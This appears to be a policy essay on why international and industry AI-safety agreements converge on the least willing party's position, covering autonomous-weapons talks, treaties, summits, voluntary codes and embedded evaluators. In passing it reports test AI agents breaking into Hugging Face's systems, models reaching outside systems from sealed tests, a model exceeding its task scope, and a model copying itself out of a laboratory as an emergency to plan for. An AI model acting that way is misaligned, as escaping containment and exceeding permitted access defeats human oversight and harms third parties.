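| Task | "Negotiate" | Avoid the word "negotiate" | "Elaborate" an instrument |
| Legal force | Binding | No commitment to binding rules | Experts to recommend a legal form in 2028 |
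| Time | One year | Five years (United States) | Two years |

Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the conference's president, the Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, explained that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". The change of verb probably matters less than the missing commitment on legal force. In 2019 the UN General Assembly asked a committee to "elaborate" a convention against cybercrime, and five years later it adopted a binding treaty, but that committee knew from the start that it was writing a convention.

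The weapons experts must recommend in 2028 whether their instrument should become a binding protocol. They have to work by consensus, so a government that refuses binding rules now can refuse them again then. The two-year deadline is therefore a smaller concession than it seems, because if the United States wants five years, it can withhold its consent in 2028 and take longer.

The outcome fits Underdal's original sentence but not the stronger reading. Turkey had said that the experts' work should not even be a step towards a binding instrument, but the new mandate keeps that possibility open.

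Reluctant states may have conceded this much because of what could happen without an agreement. The experts' old mandate was running out, and Stop Killer Robots had identified the General Assembly, where no government has a veto, as an alternative forum if the conference failed. By accepting a modest mandate, Russia and the United States kept the work in a forum where they could still block it.

### Too many reluctant states to isolate

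The talks might well have failed even without Russia's opposition, although Russia drew most of the blame. Besides the United States and Israel, six other military powers (Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey) preferred a non-binding agreement, according to Antena 3's *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici”. Rusia a blocat la ONU tratatul*, which relays The Guardian's account.

Because nine such governments were on the same side, none was isolated as Britain had been over power stations. The willing governments would have had to win over most of the nine before the rest felt isolated. They could not easily leave out all nine, because a treaty without them would not cover many of the armies and arms companies most likely to develop these weapons. The outcome therefore probably depends on several of the nine, whatever the voting rule.

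China was more open to a binding protocol than the United States, which shows that the least willing party need not be the same in every AI negotiation between them. But a state can be open to binding rules without supporting strict ones. In a 2022 working paper, China described unacceptable autonomous weapons as having several features, including that nobody can stop them once they have started and that they can learn to exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so a government could sign a ban on it and give up very little. If other governments accepted China's description to get its signature, the treaty would be binding but would require little change in what armies do.

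The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the November result a "significant achievement". She conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, Associated Press report on ABC News, 2026). The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross said governments had missed an opportunity, and Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down".

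These judgements depend partly on what the new mandate is compared with. It is a small advance on the old one, because the experts must now write an instrument and not just its elements, but it falls far short of what 98 states had asked for. The critics seem closer to the truth about the next two years, because the mandate gives reluctant governments no new reason to accept binding rules by 2028. Anews reported that procedural disputes had even stopped the conference from reviewing how members apply the existing convention.

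### The same question put to a vote

The General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament and can decide by majority, took up autonomous weapons in October 2026, a month before the Geneva conference. It passed a resolution calling for negotiations, with 163 votes in favour and five against. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026) lists the opponents as the United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea.

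Governments thus reached different results on the same weapons within weeks, under different decision rules. This is good evidence that the consensus requirement weakened the Geneva outcome, though it would be stronger if the two decisions had been equally serious. An Assembly resolution is not binding, so a government can vote for negotiations that it would later try to weaken. None of the six military powers that preferred a non-binding agreement in Geneva was among the five opponents in New York.

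Assembly votes are also a poor guide to changes in support. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recorded 164 states in favour of an earlier resolution on these weapons. Human Rights Watch's *UN: Start Talks on Treaty to Ban ‘Killer Robots’* (2025) reports that another passed in December 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. The number in favour hardly changed, although the number of states ready to negotiate in Geneva more than doubled in just over a year. The United States did not vote against the 2024 resolution. By 2026 it was voting no, but the later resolution asked for more, so the two votes don't prove that its position had hardened.

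The weapons talks are twelve years old, so their thin text is hard to blame on a lack of time. Daily Sabah (2021) reported that the 2021 review conference also ended without an agreement to start treaty negotiations. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* gave reasons that would also fit 2026: Russia did not want to restrict itself in advance, the United States preferred a non-binding text, and the Swiss delegation complained that some countries were misusing the consensus rule. If the talks only needed more time, the text should have become fuller as they matured, but the experts removed important wording at their last session.

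Disagreement about the risk is a better explanation, but the veto also matters. A government that thinks existing law is adequate will not accept much more, and under the consensus rule, no agreement can go further than that government will accept. Underdal's law applies only when there is both disagreement and a consensus rule.

Some votes are hard to explain by disagreement about risk. In 2025 the General Assembly demanded human control over the command systems of nuclear weapons, including systems that use AI. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) reports a vote of 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Britain and France voted against, although all three had declared in 2022 that they would keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. They may have disliked other parts of the resolution,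 but the votes also suggest that governments sometimes refuse to let others impose a rule that they already claim to follow.

The United States, Russia and Israel were also among five countries that opposed a separate resolution on military AI, which passed with 167 votes. The resolution asked only for informal exchanges in Geneva, so these countries cannot have been objecting only to the burden of a binding rule.

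The weapons convention can produce strict rules when its strongest members have little to lose. In 1995 its members agreed by consensus to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had come to rely on them. The decision rule was the same as in 2026, but the least willing member was prepared to accept much stricter limits. Armies may not yet have relied on autonomous weapons either when talks on them began in 2014. If so, the delay has made agreement harder, because more armies now have something to give up.

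### The Council of Europe's treaty

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, produced the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature in September 2024. Parties must ensure that the use of AI respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The treaty has no requirements specific to frontier models, such as testing before release or security for model weights.

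The hardest dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. Early drafts covered both companies and public bodies. The United States, which took part as an observer, wanted the treaty to leave companies out unless a government chose to include them. Britain, Canada and Japan were sympathetic to this position, while the European Commission wanted companies covered.

The final text requires each party to apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other private activity, each party must address the risks in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. It can either apply the treaty's obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen.

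The United States is not a member of the Council of Europe and had no vote when it adopted the treaty. The European governments could have covered companies fully and gone ahead without the United States. They compromised because a treaty on AI would look much less useful without the country where most leading developers are based. The United States was therefore pivotal in Underdal's later sense, even without a veto.

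The concession did less damage than the deletions in Geneva. European governments can still apply the full obligations to companies, and members of the European Union have their own binding AI law. As in Harstad's example of keen and reluctant states, each party can do as much as it is willing to. But the common minimum for companies is so vague that a reluctant government could declare its existing laws "appropriate measures" and change nothing. Private firms build most frontier models, so the treaty is weakest for the developers to whom a safety standard would matter most.

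The final text lets governments exempt activities that protect their national security interests, and it leaves out national defence altogether. In this case, no single reluctant party was responsible. The European Union's AI law also excludes military and national security uses, although its members negotiated it without the United States. Majority voting would still produce an exemption that nearly every government wants.

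The United States, Britain, Israel and the European Union signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty on the day it opened for signature, but it does not bind them until they ratify it. The treaty enters into force after five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members, so five small states could bring it into force without any of the governments whose consent had shaped the text. If the United States never ratifies, the other governments will have weakened the treaty and gained only an American signature.

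### Summits without a veto

A series of international AI summits shows what governments write when nobody can block the text and nothing in it is binding.

| Summit | Who endorsed the statement | Treatment of severe risks |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union | Recognised potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
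| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the European Union, without China | Plan to identify thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the United States or Britain | Little attention; focus on access and sustainability |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | Little attention; focus on access and economic benefits |

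Governments made their strongest statement about the dangers of AI at the first summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, when the two leading AI powers, the United States and China, were both willing to sign it. They added detail in Seoul, where companies also made voluntary pledges, but the next two summits, in Paris and New Delhi, moved on to other subjects. Governments therefore focused less on severe risks in their statements while AI systems were becoming more capable. The early stage of negotiations does not easily explain this trend, because early agreements would be expected to start weak and grow stronger.

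A veto cannot explain the change either, since a government that disliked a summit statement could decline to sign it. The United States and Britain did this in Paris, and the other governments went ahead without them. The American vice-president, J. D. Vance, warned in his speech against excessive regulation, while the British government complained that the statement was not clear enough about global governance and did too little to address national security. Wording that satisfied one of them might have put off the other.

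The statements changed mainly because the governments' priorities changed. A new American administration took office three weeks before the Paris summit and was much less interested in international safety rules. France and India, as hosts, wanted to attract investment and spread the benefits of AI. Hosts also like to announce a long list of signatories, which gives them a reason to remove anything controversial. This informal pressure can produce a lowest-common-denominator statement even where the formal rule does not, but a host can resist it if it cares more about the content than the number of signatories.

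Wide support for the Bletchley Declaration is weak evidence that states would support a binding standard. China and the United States could both acknowledge catastrophic risks because doing so did not require either of them to test, delay or disclose anything. If that acknowledgment had obliged governments to stop developers from releasing untested models, some of the 28 countries would probably have asked for different wording.

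In August 2025 the UN General Assembly agreed without a vote to create an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel of 40 experts. The first dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026. Governments limited both bodies to non-military uses of AI and decided that the panel's reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The dialogue is a forum for exchanging views and cannot make binding rules.

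These limits made it easier for reluctant governments to let the resolution pass. Still, in September 2025 an American official told the UN that his government rejected efforts to impose "centralized control and global governance of AI". When the Assembly voted on the panel's members in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against.

The United States could not stop other governments from setting up an advisory panel. Unlike a testing standard, the panel can do much of its work without American approval.

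### The United States and China

An agreement between the United States and China needs the consent of both, so Underdal's law should apply in its simplest form unless one government offers or threatens something outside the agreement.

In public, the Chinese government is keener on international AI rules than the American government. It published a plan for global AI governance in July 2025 and proposed a new world organisation for cooperation on AI. The American government published its own plan that month, in which it put winning the competition in AI first and criticised international bodies for promoting burdensome regulation.

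These positions don't show which government would accept the stricter standard. China risks little by calling for global rules while the United States is refusing them. If the two began to discuss inspections, China might become the more reluctant, since Chatham House judges that China could not let outsiders examine confidential model weights and training. The United States might accept inspections more readily than a limit on training, or reject both.

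The clearest written result of US-China talks on AI so far came in November 2024, before President Trump returned to office. President Biden and President Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement. It was specific but included no way to check compliance, and it probably required little change from either side.

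In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed on a channel for communicating about AI incidents. A channel does not by itself require developers to report incidents, as an incident-reporting standard would. Rivals can accept such a measure easily because both benefit from avoiding a misunderstanding and neither has to slow down its AI development. Its usefulness will depend on whether officials use it in a crisis. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had long had ways to contact each other.

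Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November 2026, the same week as the weapons conference in Geneva. Trump spoke afterwards of guardrails "on a minimal basis" but did not define them. According to Antena 3 and RBC-Ukraine, the United States told the Geneva conference that the two leaders had discussed the need for human control over autonomous weapons. Neither government put an understanding on military decisions into a written statement.

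The American position in Geneva that week suggests that such an understanding was limited. The United States could tell other governments that its president had discussed human control with Xi and still refuse to commit to a binding rule on it. China had expressed openness to a protocol, so the United States was the less willing of the two, at least on making rules legally binding.

An unwritten understanding may still restrain both leaders if each believes the other means it. But it gives their armed forces no definite rules to follow, and neither government could show that the other had broken it.

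## What rival firms agree to

Firms that build frontier models also make safety agreements with one another and with governments. No firm has a formal veto, since the others can usually sign without it. But a reluctant firm can still hold the others back if they won't accept costs that it avoids.

### How commercial rivalry slowed internet standards

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the technical standards that let computers exchange data. Its committees decide by "rough consensus", which requires the support of well over half of the active participants, but not all. Most of its early members were academic and government researchers. As the internet became commercial, the share of participants from private organisations rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80 per cent in 2001. Firms such as Microsoft and AOL brought competing proposals to the same committee.

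Simcoe (2010), in *Standard Setting Committees*, used records of 3,521 drafts submitted between 1993 and 2003 to measure how much rivalry between firms slowed the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF). Later standards might have taken longer simply because they were more complicated, so Simcoe compared standards with the IETF's informational and experimental papers. These papers go through the same review but carry no official endorsement, so firms have little reason to fight over them. As committees became more commercial, standards took longer to finish, but the other papers did not.

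Each extra percentage point of private-sector participation added an estimated 7.8 days to the time needed to agree on a standard. Private participation rose by about 30 points, which implies a delay of about eight months in a process that took two years on average. When Simcoe compared only documents from the same committee, the estimate fell to 5.4 days per point, or a little over five months in total. The published article, Simcoe (2012), also links the slowdown to conflicts over who would gain from the standards.

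In Simcoe's model, rivalry causes wasteful delay only if the winners find it hard to compensate the losers. The data fit this. Standards with academic or non-profit authors were delayed an extra three to six months, perhaps because those authors had no patents or other products to trade for support. Firms negotiating AI safety rules may have the same difficulty if they have little to offer one another in return for consent.

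The study measured delay, so it cannot show whether rivalry made the standards weaker. Internet firms also had a strong reason to follow a standard once it existed, because customers want products that work together. AI developers have no such reason to follow a safety standard, and may gain by ignoring it while their rivals comply.

### Who joined the chemical industry's code

American chemical companies created a safety and environmental code called Responsible Care in 1989, five years after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Every member of the main trade association had to adopt it. The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. Companies assessed their own progress. When King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, the association had never expelled a company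 for falling short.

Their study, published in 2000, covered 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They compared the toxic emissions each facility reported to the government, weighted by how poisonous the chemicals were, with those of similar-sized facilities in the same line of business.

Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members in the main comparisons. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but few companies joined or left during the period, which limited what that test could detect. Neither method showed that members improved faster.

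A safety code can attract careless companies through adverse selection. Suppose customers and regulators can see which companies have a membership badge but not how each one behaves. A careless company then gains more from the badge than a careful one because it has more to hide, and without inspections it can get the badge without following the code. As careless companies join, outsiders learn less from the badge, and careful companies have less reason to want it.

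Members' higher reported emissions may partly reflect more honest reporting. The industry's total emissions also fell by almost half over the decade. But only non-members began improving faster after 1990, so it is hard to credit the code with members' improvement.

King and Lenox contrast this with the American nuclear power industry, which set up its own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident. That body could report a badly run plant to the government regulator, and on one occasion the regulator ordered a shutdown. They suggest that self-regulation may need well-informed outsiders to impose penalties, partly because competition law often prevents rivals from penalising one another. King similarly argues in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation* that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation,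 and often use third parties to check compliance.

### Why a firm might want a stricter rule

A firm may support a strict common rule because it already complies. If a developer already gives outside evaluators sixty days with each model, a sixty-day rule requires it to change almost nothing and stops competitors from releasing sooner.

A rule can also help a firm by raising its rivals' costs. Suppose outside tests cost $20 million per model. A developer that earns $2 billion from a model pays 1 per cent of that revenue for testing, while one that earns $100 million pays 20 per cent. The larger developer might welcome the rule even if neither had run such tests before. American banks wanted the Basel rule to cover Japanese banks for a similar reason, and chemical firms with substitutes to sell could gain from limits on ozone-depleting chemicals. This motive can produce a strict rule, but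 the firm will prefer whichever requirement hurts its competitors most, which may not be the one that makes models safest.

Firms also suffer for one another's accidents. After Bhopal, polls showed that most Americans did not distinguish individual chemical companies from the industry. Nash, who studied American trade associations' environmental codes, found that the codes arose only in industries that the public and government distrusted or considered unsafe.

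AI companies had a similar experience in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had reached outside organisations' systems from tests that should have been sealed off. By October the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the whole industry, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A developer that expects to be investigated for a rival's mistakes has a reason to make the rival more careful, but an equally strong reason to join a code that only looks reassuring, as the chemical companies did.

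### Promises made in Seoul

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit the following February. The framework would state the level at which the company considered risks intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model it could not keep below that level.

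That last promise was stricter than anything governments had agreed on, but each company could set its own thresholds, choose its own tests and decide whether its safeguards were adequate. A company that set its thresholds high enough could keep the promise without changing its plans. The commitments had no common minimum for a reluctant signatory to weaken, so they resemble the individual pledges that did poorly in the Munich experiment.

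METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted 12 companies with published safety policies in 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. xAI published a draft in time for the Paris summit, missed its own May deadline for finishing it, and released a final version in August. Several other signatories had published nothing comparable by METR's count, and they faced no penalty. The commitments probably encouraged some companies to write their first policy, but they added little for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had published theirs before signing.

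### The European code of practice

The European Union's AI Act places binding duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most capable ones. A code of practice, finished in July 2025, gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to the most capable models.

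Independent experts wrote the code after consulting hundreds of companies, researchers and campaign groups, and they published three drafts before the final version. Because the experts wrote the text, no company could veto it, but a company could refuse to sign it. This gave the drafters a reason to write a code that the main developers would sign.

Some of the changes made the code less demanding. An earlier draft required companies to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination. The third draft, in March 2025, made this optional and kept assessment compulsory for four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. The final text keeps those four and also requires companies to look for other serious risks, including risks to fundamental rights. It generally requires independent outside evaluation, but exempts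 models similar to others already shown to be safe, and companies that search for qualified evaluators but find none.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the code. Meta refused, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to other parts, especially the copyright rules.

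Splitting the code into chapters let xAI accept the safety duties without those it disliked more, so this pattern doesn't suggest that safety was always the hardest part to accept. The split raised participation in the chapter that matters most for frontier risks without weakening that chapter for anyone else.

The AI Act also made refusing to sign less attractive, because Meta and xAI still had to comply with it and show regulators how. In Underdal's terms, the default outcome was a binding law, and the code offered companies an easier way to satisfy it. The drafters could therefore ask for more than a purely voluntary pledge would have obtained. But much of the safety chapter resembles what the leading developers had already promised, so signing may have changed their behaviour less than the chapter's length suggests.

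### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* quotes a clause that encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator".

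The clause leaves the important terms open. An auditor might spend four months with unreleased models or a few days reading documents, and either arrangement could count as a partnership. CNBC reported that companies still had to settle who would pay the evaluators, what access they would have and who they would report to.

Meta and xAI both signed this text, though Meta had rejected the European code and xAI had accepted only one of its three chapters. That fits the idea that negotiators get more signatures by asking for less. But the two texts differed in other ways that could also explain the signatures. A company might sign an accord at the president's request to stay on good terms with him, and by September 2026 the summer's incidents had made it harder for companies to refuse outside scrutiny publicly.

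### Safeguards that depend on rivals

A company can also tie its own safety rules to what competitors do. OpenAI added such a clause in April 2025 to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it handles dangerous capabilities. The clause lets OpenAI relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the other developer.

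Two of OpenAI's rivals took similar positions. Anthropic's October 2024 policy allowed it to lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent measures. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

Suppose three firms' safeguards score 80, 50 and 20, and such clauses allow the two stricter firms to drop to 5 points above the least careful competitor. Both can then go down to 25. If a newcomer releases a powerful model with safeguards that score 10, they can go down to 15. The newcomer's choice determines how careful the two firms have to be, even though neither needs its consent, just as the least willing party's limit does under Underdal's law.

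The companies argue that strict safeguards achieve little once a dangerous capability is available elsewhere. This is fairly convincing for deliberate misuse. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one unguarded model, so a second adds little danger. The argument is much less convincing for accidents. If each careless developer has an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of a model in a given year, three such developers create a combined risk of about 14 per cent.

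Even for misuse, the argument depends on the unguarded model remaining available. If a government forces the careless firm to withdraw it, the other two firms' relaxed safeguards become the weakest on the market until those firms tighten them again.

In principle, a conditional clause could also discourage carelessness, much as the compulsory minimum discouraged low proposals in the laboratory games. A firm might hesitate to cut its safeguards if it knows its competitors will follow and remove its advantage. But OpenAI promises to remain more protective than the careless firm, which would therefore keep part of its lead. The clause can deter only a firm that expects its competitors to respond quickly or worries about how safe its competitors' models are.

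Anthropic's earlier safety policy promised to pause development if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that, under a February 2026 revision, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the most capable models.

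If every developer adopted this rule, none would pause in a close race, because none would have a significant lead. They might all prefer a joint pause to continuing, but each would be waiting for a lead that the others' progress prevented. A joint agreement could solve this, because a developer would not need a lead if it knew its rivals would also stop.

Anthropic's reasoning may still be right in some cases. A developer that pauses alone falls behind, and whether that makes the world safer depends on who moves ahead. The revised policy also commits Anthropic to matching or exceeding its competitors' safety efforts, so improvements in their efforts can also raise its own.

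Companies sometimes hold back a product without waiting for their rivals to do the same. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of a new model because, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. The decision may have been partly commercial, since an unreliable product can harm the company that sells it. It still shows that a company can keep stricter safeguards than its least careful competitor.

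### A promise to match a competitor

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace of frontier development. He also committed the company to embedding independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pledged that day to do the same.

OpenAI thus moved towards the more demanding company's position, the opposite of what its 2025 clause allows. Matching Anthropic was attractive partly because the summer's incidents had damaged trust in both companies. If Anthropic had let outsiders in and OpenAI had not, customers, employees and politicians might have asked what OpenAI was hiding. The pledge also committed OpenAI to little when Altman made it, because neither company had settled what employee-level access would mean.

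The harder negotiations came afterwards. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the negotiations said Anthropic had become more open as the talks went on.

In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

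### What the evaluators can see and publish

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October 2026 in *An update on independent evaluators*. It gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

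Two of OpenAI's assessors published detailed terms, Apollo Research in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. The table compares these terms with METR's at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Not limited to a short pilot | Four months | Six weeks |
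| Access | Similar to internal risk teams, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Selected models, training records and approved staff | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Publication | No veto by Anthropic; narrow redactions that METR can dispute publicly | OpenAI may ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may ask to remove non-public information; no published results on internal-only models |

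Transluce said its access was not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Apollo's assessors can publish what they learn from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted Sydney Von Arx, the founder of a safety research group, who objected that no assessor could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation existed yet and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

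METR has less freedom at OpenAI than at Anthropic. It will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards) and can set its own priorities within that run. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI acknowledged this scope was narrower than METR had proposed in October. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but Goodfire will also publish some of them.

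In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme but argues that it does not meet Altman's pledge, noting that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. On this reading, the accord gave OpenAI an easier promise to keep, so a vague agreement that every company could sign may have made it easier for one of them to fall short of a stricter promise it had made alone. OpenAI's motives are hard to verify, but its published terms clearly support the criticism about access.

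The programme still goes well beyond OpenAI's earlier practice. The outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material to review that they left much of the analysis to AI agents. Apollo's team will have four months. Anthropic's pledge therefore seems to have made OpenAI willing to allow more than before, though not as much as Anthropic.

Anthropic does not give all its evaluators the same terms as METR. SecureBio, a non-profit reviewing the biological and chemical weapons part of Anthropic's risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic pays Accenture, another evaluator, and the two companies already had a joint business group. Other evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have significant commercial ties to the companies they assess.

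King and Lenox would expect trouble under these conditions, because each company chooses its evaluators and no outside body can penalise it for breaking its promise. The evaluators' strongest protection is the right to tell the public what they could not examine. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Its pilot was due to begin in early December. The two organisations plan a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027, but they have not settled the details.

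## How far the argument applies to states backing rival AI developers

A government can require its own developers to follow a safety rule, which developers cannot do to one another. But nobody can require the American and Chinese governments to agree on a rule, so talks between them come close to the situation Underdal described. His law holds when the reluctant state is pivotal, when nobody offers it anything outside the rule, and when each state cares only about its own payoff. Frontier AI fits the first condition better than the other two. The result also depends on how the danger arises and how quickly the technology changes, which his law leaves out.

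### A few states, each hard to bypass

Training a frontier model takes so many chips and so much money that few firms can do it. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that international rules could therefore focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies.

Having few parties should make agreement easier. In Harstad's example, ten countries all benefit from a project only about 35 per cent of the time, while two countries would both benefit 81 per cent of the time. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026), a model of competing AI laboratories, adds that small numbers make it easier to find partners and notice violations. Rivals still have to divide the gains from each deal, draw up terms without first revealing their secrets, and build a way to check on each other.

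Because so few states back leading AI developers, each one is hard to leave out. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, similarly puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones.

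On these estimates, whether a state is pivotal depends on how long the agreement has to last. A pause could work without China for about half a year, and without the smaller AI powers for perhaps two years. The United States and China are therefore pivotal to almost any lasting limit on frontier development, and other states become pivotal to longer ones.

Scher and colleagues propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, supervise those between 10²² and 10²⁴, and track AI chips. They expect nearly all other states to join, including reluctant ones, because the coalition would offer security and access to AI infrastructure and impose sanctions where necessary.

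The Basel Accord gives some support to the prediction that other states would join once the United States and China had agreed, since two financial centres were enough to bring in Japan. But the prediction assumes that the United States and China have already agreed, and neither can isolate the other as New York and London isolated Tokyo. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal would also give up the American lead and risk exposing sensitive information, and that the political will for it does not exist yet.

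In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) considers uniform, binding global standards unrealistic while governments mistrust each other, hide what they can do and have different priorities. Mengesha recommends starting with smaller arrangements that can later be joined together. Developers, cloud companies and government agencies would file plans with a public registry for particular emergencies, such as a model copying itself out of a laboratory. One country could begin alone or with an ally.

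The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Scher and colleagues describe what could happen once both governments are alarmed, while Mengesha describes present conditions. The November 2026 summit suggests that Mengesha is right about the present. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

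The registry addresses a smaller problem, though. A plan for dealing with an escaped model is useful even if only half the developers file one, but it doesn't stop anyone from training the model. Small coalitions could share many such plans without limiting what the leading developers build.

### When a safety rule changes who is ahead

Underdal assumed that states ignore what others gain. In a race, even a state that cares only about itself can act as if it resented its rival's success, because anything that improves the rival's chance of winning reduces its own.

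Suppose two states face a 10 per cent chance of an AI disaster that would cause each a loss of 200. A safety rule would halve that chance, which is worth 10 to each state. But the rule would slow one state's developers more than the other's and lower that state's chance of winning the race by 5 percentage points. If winning is worth 100 more than losing, that state accepts the rule because its expected loss in the race is only 5, but if winning is worth 300 more, it refuses because the expected loss rises to 15.

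In either case, the rule is worth 20 to the two states combined, since one state's loss in the race is the other's gain. The favoured state could therefore pay its rival the missing 5 and still be much better off. A rule that slowed both states equally would need no payment.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model of a leading state and a lagging one. When the winner's advantage is smaller, a mutual pause is stable under more conditions. Moderate uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible also helps, because neither state can be sure that a sprint would succeed. If the model is right, a breakthrough that convinced both governments that superintelligence was close could make a pause harder to agree on as the danger grew.

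*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models states that can develop a dangerous military technology faster by taking less care, at the risk of a disaster that would hurt everyone. Races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, that is, when a small lead greatly improves a state's chance of winning. In such a race, even a short delay could be unacceptable. Sixty days of testing would use up more than a quarter of a seven-month American lead if it delayed only American developers, but the lead would stay the same if it delayed Chinese developers equally.

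Rivals in a decisive race are therefore likely to insist on equal duties. But formally equal duties can have unequal effects. For example, a cap on the size of training runs most restricts whichever rival has the most chips.

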